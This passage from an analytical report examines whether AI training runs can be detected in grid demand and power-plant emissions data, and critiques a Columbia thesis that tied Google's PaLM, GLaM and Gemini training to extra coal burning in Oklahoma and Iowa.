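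Better statistics would help only to a limited extent, because even a perfect test would detect real changes in demand that have other causes. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 cases contain a training run, and that the current test reports a step in 20 percent of the other 900, with 5 percentage points due to statistical false alarms and 15 due to real changes with other causes. A perfect test would detect all 100 runs and raise no false alarms, but it would also detect the 135 real changes with other causes. The probability of a run, given a step, would be 100 out of 235, or 43 percent.

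The result depends heavily on the starting probability. Where a developer has just finished a large AI campus, 50 percent might be more reasonable than 10. With the other assumptions unchanged, a step would raise the probability of a run to 71 percent. But a new campus also adds chips in blocks for other purposes, so steps without a run would be more common there. If their rate were 40 percent instead of 20, a step would raise the probability of a run to only 56 percent.

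A company statement would raise the probability of a run in the original example. Suppose developers name the site and season of a run in 40 percent of the cases where one began, and a misleading statement of this kind appears in 2 percent of the others. Among the 230 cases with a step, 20 of the 50 with a run and about 4 of the 180 without one would have a statement. The probability of a run given both a step and a statement would then be about 85 percent. The statement alone would give 69 percent, so most of the certainty comes from the statement, and the step provides a partial check on it.

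This calculation assumes that the step and the statement are independent, which is often wrong for outside records. A permit, a satellite image and a news story about the same campus all result from the same building, which would be there whether or not anyone was training in it. If an analyst decided that each of the three tripled the odds of a run, counting them separately would raise the probability from 22 percent to 88 percent, while counting them once would raise it to 45 percent.

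## A published attempt: Google's runs in Oklahoma and Iowa

At least one researcher has tried to trace specific training runs in public data about the American grid. In *The Hidden Environmental Footprints of Large-Scale AI Training*, a master's thesis at Columbia University, Choi (2026) linked three Google models to extra coal burning near two of the company's data centers. Choi matched the language models GLaM and PaLM to Mayes County, Oklahoma, from November 2021 to February 2022, and Gemini 1.0 to Council Bluffs, Iowa, from May to August 2023.

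Choi wanted to measure pollution, not detect secret training runs. The thesis looks at power plants instead of testing hourly demand for a change, because when a data center draws more electricity, some plant has to generate it. The thesis is still a useful test case because Google has published enough about GLaM and PaLM to check the result. The extra coal power that Choi found in Oklahoma is about 60 times what PaLM could have used, even under generous assumptions.

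### How the study works

Choi began by inferring where and when Google trained the models. In May 2022 Google announced a cluster of 9,000 of its TPU v4 chips in Oklahoma. PaLM, which Google had presented a month earlier, used 6,144 TPU v4 chips, and Choi reasoned that no other site had enough of them. GLaM's paper had come out in December 2021, so November to February seemed a likely window for both models.

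For Gemini, Choi relied on press reports and Google's May 2023 statement that the model was still in training. Council Bluffs was a candidate because it used more water than any other Google site in 2023, and data centers use a lot of water for cooling.

The next step was to find the power plants most likely to supply each site. In the markets that cover Oklahoma and Iowa, electricity prices vary by location, and part of each local price, the congestion component, reflects full power lines. When the lines into an area are full, plants inside it have to meet any extra demand, and the price there changes. If the congestion component at a plant rises and falls with the one at the data center, the same full lines probably affect both.

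Choi measured this with principal component analysis, which reduces the price movements at all locations to a few shared patterns. Up to ten patterns explained about 80 percent of the variation. Each location has a list of numbers for how strongly it follows each pattern, and the closeness of two locations is the cosine of the angle between their lists. The cosine is 1 if the locations follow the patterns in the same proportions and 0 if they are unrelated. With only two patterns, a data center at (0.6, 0.8) and a plant at (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.96, while the same data center and a plant at (0.8, −0.6) would score 0.

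Choi used only prices from before the suspected training. Choi counted plants that scored at least 0.67 as close to the data center and plants that scored between −0.1 and 0.1 as distant. Oklahoma had only two close coal plants and 17 distant ones, and Iowa had only three close and 13 distant. A measure based on the physical properties of the lines would have been better, but the federal energy regulator refused Choi's request for the data.

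The last step was to estimate how much the close plants would have emitted without the training runs. Choi used a relative of the synthetic control described earlier, called synthetic difference-in-differences. A computer picks a weighted mix of distant plants whose past emissions ran parallel to those of the close plants, and also gives weights to the earlier months. The effect in a given month is

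(close plants − mix) in that month − (close plants − mix) before training.

If the close plants used to emit 20 kilotonnes (thousand tonnes) of CO2 a month more than the mix, and in November they emit 130 kilotonnes more, the estimated effect is 110 kilotonnes. The emissions data come from monitors in the plants' smokestacks, which report hourly to the Environmental Protection Agency. Choi also adjusted for weather, local incomes and employment, and the usual mix of fuels in each month.

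### The coal results

The table below gives Choi's estimated increases in CO2 emissions, in tonnes, for the months in which the increase was statistically significant. The last column converts them to continuous power, assuming that a coal plant emits one tonne per MWh. The thesis's averages for the two Oklahoma plants are 4.30 kilotonnes emitted for every 4.32 GWh generated, which supports that rate if the thesis's "GW" means gigawatt-hours.

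| Month | Close coal plants | Extra CO2 per plant | Extra CO2 in total | Significant at | Equivalent power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 2 (Oklahoma) | 151 kt | 302 kt | 5% | 419 MW |
| January 2022 | 2 (Oklahoma) | 114 kt | 227 kt | 5% | 305 MW |
| February 2022 | 2 (Oklahoma) | 130 kt | 259 kt | 5% | 386 MW |
| June 2023 | 3 (Iowa) | 105 kt | 315 kt | 10% | 437 MW |
| July 2023 | 3 (Iowa) | 160 kt | 479 kt | 10% | 644 MW |

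The three Oklahoma months add up to 0.788 million tonnes. Adding the Iowa months, which pass only the looser 10 percent test, doubles the total to 1.582 million. Choi's abstract gives a range of 0.8 to 1.6 million tonnes for the two training events together, but the lower figure covers only Oklahoma. At the government's 2023 estimate of $191 of damage per tonne, the range amounts to about $150 million to $300 million in damage.

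Natural gas plants showed no comparable rise. Choi attributes this to training runs needing steady power, which suits coal plants better than gas plants that start and stop with the daily peak.

### Comparing the coal with the chips

Over the 2,136 hours of the three Oklahoma months, 0.788 million tonnes corresponds to about 370 MW of continuous output. PaLM's 6,144 chips would have drawn about 6 MW at one kilowatt each, and they used much less.

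A run's energy is the product of its chip count, hours, power per chip and overhead factor, as in the Grok 4 example. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022), written mostly by Google staff, puts the overhead factor at about 1.10 in large cloud data centers. *Astronomia ex machina* (2022), a review of neural networks in astronomy, quotes the other numbers from the PaLM paper. Google trained PaLM on 6,144 chips for 1,200 hours and 3,072 chips for another 336 hours, and measured 378.5 watts per chip. That comes to about 3,180 MWh, or 3,500 MWh with overhead. While all 6,144 chips were running, PaLM drew about 2.6 MW, including overhead.

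GLaM's training run was smaller still. *GLaM* (2021), Google's paper on the model, reports that the full training used 456 MWh. An earlier stage of the training ran on 1,024 chips for 574 hours and used 213 MWh, an average power of 0.37 MW.

| | Energy | Average power |
|---|---|---|
| GLaM, as reported | 456 MWh | about 0.4 MW |
| PaLM, with overhead | about 3,500 MWh | about 2.6 MW with all chips running |
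| Extra coal output in Choi's three Oklahoma months | about 788,000 MWh | about 370 MW |

The two runs together used about 4,000 MWh, so the extra coal output is roughly 200 times too large.

The comparison doesn't depend on Google's claims about clean energy. *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (2022) quotes Google's estimate that PaLM's training emitted 240.5 tonnes of CO2. Google calculated this with the data center's net emissions rate. Choi reasonably objects to this method because a contract for wind power doesn't determine which plant responds when a data center draws more electricity. But even if coal plants had supplied all the electricity for PaLM's training, they would have emitted about 3,500 tonnes, less than half a percent of 788,000.

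Other work at the site can't easily account for the gap. All 9,000 chips that Google announced in Oklahoma would draw less than 4 MW at PaLM's measured power. Google used 15.4 TWh in 2020, or about 1,750 MW on average. Patterson and colleagues found that machine learning used 10 to 15 percent of Google's energy in one week of April in each of 2019, 2020 and 2021. At that share, Google's AI computing worldwide, including both training and inference, averaged roughly 175 to 265 MW. Even allowing for growth by the end of 2021, 370 MW of extra training in one Oklahoma county is not credible.

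A small load could in principle have a large effect on one coal plant. Coal units can't run below a certain output, so a few extra megawatts might occasionally lead an operator to start a unit of several hundred megawatts. Other plants would then cut back by nearly the same amount, so emissions across the region would rise much less than emissions from the nearby plants. In that case, the increase in coal generation would be a poor measure of the training run's size.

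The Iowa figures have a similar problem, although Google hasn't published Gemini's energy use. Choi considers 100 to 300 MW plausible for the whole Council Bluffs data center, but the July estimate implies 644 MW of extra coal power. In an earlier set of slides, *Hidden Environmental Footprints of AI Training* (2025), Choi estimated that training Gemini used as much energy as 6,000 to 10,000 households use in a year. At about 1.1 kW per home, the figure used above, that is 57,000 to 96,000 MWh, or roughly 20 to 32 MW if Google spread it over the four months from May to August. The extra coal output in June and July alone would be about 794,000 MWh.

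### Two or three plants

The chips can't account for the coal result, so something else probably changed at the plants, or the test produced false positives. With so few nearby plants, it is hard to tell which.

Choi estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on many random samples of the plants, drawn with replacement. When only two of 19 plants are close to the data center, more than half of the samples leave out at least one of them, so the resulting error estimates aren't reliable.

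A simpler check is to pretend that other plants were the close ones. Oklahoma's two close plants and 17 distant ones make 171 possible pairs. An analyst could run the whole method on each pair and see where the real pair ranks. If the rise in Oklahoma is significant at the 5 percent level, the real pair should be among the top eight. The same check in Iowa would use 560 possible groups of three.

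The thesis's main tables, which use logarithms of emissions, contain 88 estimates for different months, fuels and pollutants. Of these, 19 are significant at 5 percent, compared with about four expected by chance. But the estimates are far from independent, so the excess might not mean that the plants behaved differently. A coal plant that runs more emits more CO2, sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides at once, so one event at one plant can produce three significant results.

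The changes in daily pattern don't point specifically to training either. In May 2023 the nearby coal plants in Iowa shifted their output toward the daytime, but the shift had faded by June. Choi attributes the shift to daytime grid constraints early in the training, and its fading to the chips' steady demand. Nearby gas plants ran relatively more at night that summer in Iowa, but not during the Oklahoma runs. Training runs draw about the same power day and night, so it would be odd if they caused all of these patterns.

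### Different months in different models

Choi ran the analysis with two models, one measuring emissions in tonnes and the other using logarithms to measure proportional change. The models gave different results for which months emissions rose.

| | Significant in tonnes | Significant in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma, 5% level | November, January, February | December |
| Oklahoma, 10% level only | None | November |
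| Iowa, 5% level | None | June |
| Iowa, 10% level only | June, July | None |

Choi describes December 2021 as the likely overlap of the GLaM and PaLM runs, when demand should have been highest, and the logarithmic model shows its largest increase in that month. But when the effect is estimated in tonnes, the December increase isn't statistically significant even at the 10 percent level, so the total of 0.788 million tonnes leaves that month out.

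The models also give different sizes for the increase. The logarithmic estimate for December is 3.16, which means emissions rose about 24-fold. But the close Oklahoma plants emitted 4.3 kilotonnes a day before the training, or about 130 kilotonnes a month, so the estimated extra 114 to 151 kilotonnes would only about double their emissions. For June 2023 in Iowa, Choi reads a logarithmic estimate of 0.935 as a rise of about 90 percent. Converted exactly, it is a rise of 155 percent, while the model in tonnes gives about 46 percent.

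The likely cause is days when a plant was off. Choi added 1 to every value so that zeros would have a logarithm, much as Majumder did with the mining data. Suppose the model uses daily emissions in tonnes. A day at 4,300 tonnes then counts as about 8.4, and a day with the plant off counts as 0. If a plant goes from running on 60 percent of days to 96 percent, its average logarithm rises by 3. That looks like a 20-fold increase, although emissions rose by only 60 percent. Choi recognizes the problem and uses the model in tonnes for the totals.

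Those totals are probably too high, because they include only the statistically significant months and a test this weak tends to overstate the effects it detects.

### Fuel prices and outages

The adjustments that Choi lists do not include fuel prices or plant outages. Both can change a coal plant's output by hundreds of megawatts.

Natural gas cost roughly twice as much in the winter of 2021–22 as in 2020, when Choi's comparison period begins. Expensive gas makes coal plants cheaper by comparison, so they run more. The distant coal plants faced high gas prices too, and the method would cancel the effect if all the plants had responded equally, but they probably didn't. Before the training, the close Oklahoma plants ran at about 25 percent of capacity and the distant ones at about 50 percent, on the thesis's averages. A plant that is often too expensive to run has more room to increase its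 output when gas prices rise. Gas prices can't explain the Iowa result in 2023, when gas was cheap again.

Outages matter because so few plants are close. If one of the two Oklahoma plants had been shut for repairs during the most heavily weighted earlier months, its return would look like a large increase. An outage at a distant plant with a large weight in the mix would also look like a large increase, because the mix would fall while the close plants stayed level.

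Choi looked for other new customers near the sites. In Oklahoma, a cryptocurrency miner started its first 10 MW only in the second quarter of 2022, and an electric vehicle maker was still planning its factory. Other customers are harder to rule out in Iowa. Choi lists over 75 MW of cryptocurrency mining there by the end of 2023 and dismisses it as small next to a data center, but it is more than twice the 20 to 32 MW that the slides imply for Gemini. One of the thesis's sources for growth in Iowa's demand is a report that Choi labels AI-generated and unverified, and it attributes the growth to Microsoft.

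### Guessed sites and dates

The Oklahoma site is a good guess, because Patterson and colleagues say that GLaM ran in Google's Oklahoma data center, and *TPU v4* (2023), Google's paper about the chip, says that all the TPU v4s in Google's cloud service are in Oklahoma.

The dates are less certain. At 0.37 MW, GLaM would take about 51 days to use 456 MWh, and the paper with the results came out in December 2021. Unless Google used many more chips for the final stretch, training probably began by October, before Choi's window opens. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (April 2021) reports that Google was already installing TPU v4s, many of them in Oklahoma, so there was activity before the window too. PaLM's stated running time adds up to 64 days, about half of the four-month window.

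It is unclear where Google trained Gemini. Google's report, *Gemini* (2023), says that Ultra, the largest version, was trained on a large fleet of TPU v4s "across multiple datacenters". Council Bluffs may have been one of them, but an unknown part of the run's power would then have been used outside Iowa.

Choi has also placed key phases of Gemini's training at Google's data center in The Dalles, Oregon, in *The Hidden Environmental and Climate Footprint of Frontier AI* (2025), a published conference abstract. The abstract draws on EIA-930 and reports a sharp rise in electricity imports into the Bonneville Power Administration's area starting in mid-2023, and higher emissions at two coal plants in the region that exports to Bonneville's area. Choi's September 2025 slides also chart these imports, but as a possible sign that Google had shifted work to Oregon while it trained Gemini in Iowa.

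Imports are a poor substitute for demand in Bonneville's area, because they also rise when local plants produce less. The area relies heavily on dams, so a dry year would raise imports even with no new customers. According to the abstract, weather and economic factors don't explain the increase, but the demand series in the same dataset would be more direct evidence.

### Earlier versions and Choi's own caveats

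The Iowa result changed a good deal in four months.

| Version | Plants that responded | Extra CO2 |
|---|---|---|
| Slides, September 2025 | Gas plants, May to September 2023 | about 480 kt |
| Poster, October 2025 | Gas plants from January to April, coal plants from May to September | about 774 kt |
| Thesis, January 2026 | Coal plants, June and July | 794 kt |

In the September slides, the close group contained no coal plants, and Choi noted that "Pre-trends are not ideal", meaning that the close and distant plants had already been diverging before the training supposedly began. In Choi's October poster, also titled *Hidden Environmental Footprints of AI Training*, the close group included coal plants, which accounted for most of the increase. The thesis then changed the method for ranking plants and added the weighted mix. Revising a method is normal in unfinished research, but the totals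 look more consistent than the evidence behind them, because the fuel that supposedly supplied Gemini changed from gas to coal.

Choi acknowledges several limits of the thesis. Sorting plants into close and distant is crude, because the nearest plants may have to run anyway to support local voltage while plants slightly farther away respond to changes in demand. The training windows come from public announcements, not computing logs. Google trained so many models in Oklahoma after PaLM that Choi found no quiet period there to compare with Gemini's training. Choi also advises reading the damage estimates conservatively until someone analyzes more detailed data on plant operations.

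Choi errs in the other direction on the size of the effect, though, by calling the estimates a likely lower bound. The thesis reasons that Google may have moved other computing away from the two sites to make room, which would raise emissions elsewhere, and that earlier training in Oklahoma would make the increase look smaller than it was. But the energy figures for PaLM and GLaM rule out a lower bound, at least for Oklahoma. The thesis cites both papers but doesn't compare the models' energy use with its own result.

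There seems to be no published reply to the thesis. The *Works in Progress* page on Choi's website still listed the project in May 2026, with no later version.

### Would it work on a run today?

PaLM drew about 2.6 MW, so the 200 MW run used as an example throughout this report is almost 80 times larger. The wrong result for PaLM therefore doesn't prove that a 200 MW run would leave no trace in grid data. The size check that rules out the Oklahoma result would also be less decisive now, because a large AI site could cause an increase of 300 or 400 MW.

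Choi's method would still probably miss a 200 MW run. The Iowa estimates give a rough measure of its sensitivity. The June increase of 315 kilotonnes was statistically significant at the 10 percent level but not at the 5 percent level, so it was between about 1.64 and 1.96 times its standard error. The standard error was therefore 160 to 190 kilotonnes, or 220 to 270 MW. Multiplying by 2.8, as before, gives a smallest detectable change of about 620 to 740 MW. The same calculation for July gives 920 to 1,090 MW.

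Even if the three nearby coal plants supplied all the power for a 200 MW run, the test would detect it in a given month only 8 to 15 percent of the time. Wind farms, gas plants and imports would supply some of the power, which would make the signal smaller. For a run the size of PaLM, the chance of a significant result is no higher than the test's 5 percent false alarm rate.

Using hourly demand avoids guessing which power plants respond. The Grand River Dam Authority, the utility that supplies the Mayes County site, belongs to the Southwest Power Pool, which reports demand by member utility in EIA-930. The data go back to 2018, so anyone can check whether the utility's demand rose by close to 370 MW in November 2021. If it didn't, the coal plants were supplying someone else or replacing other plants.
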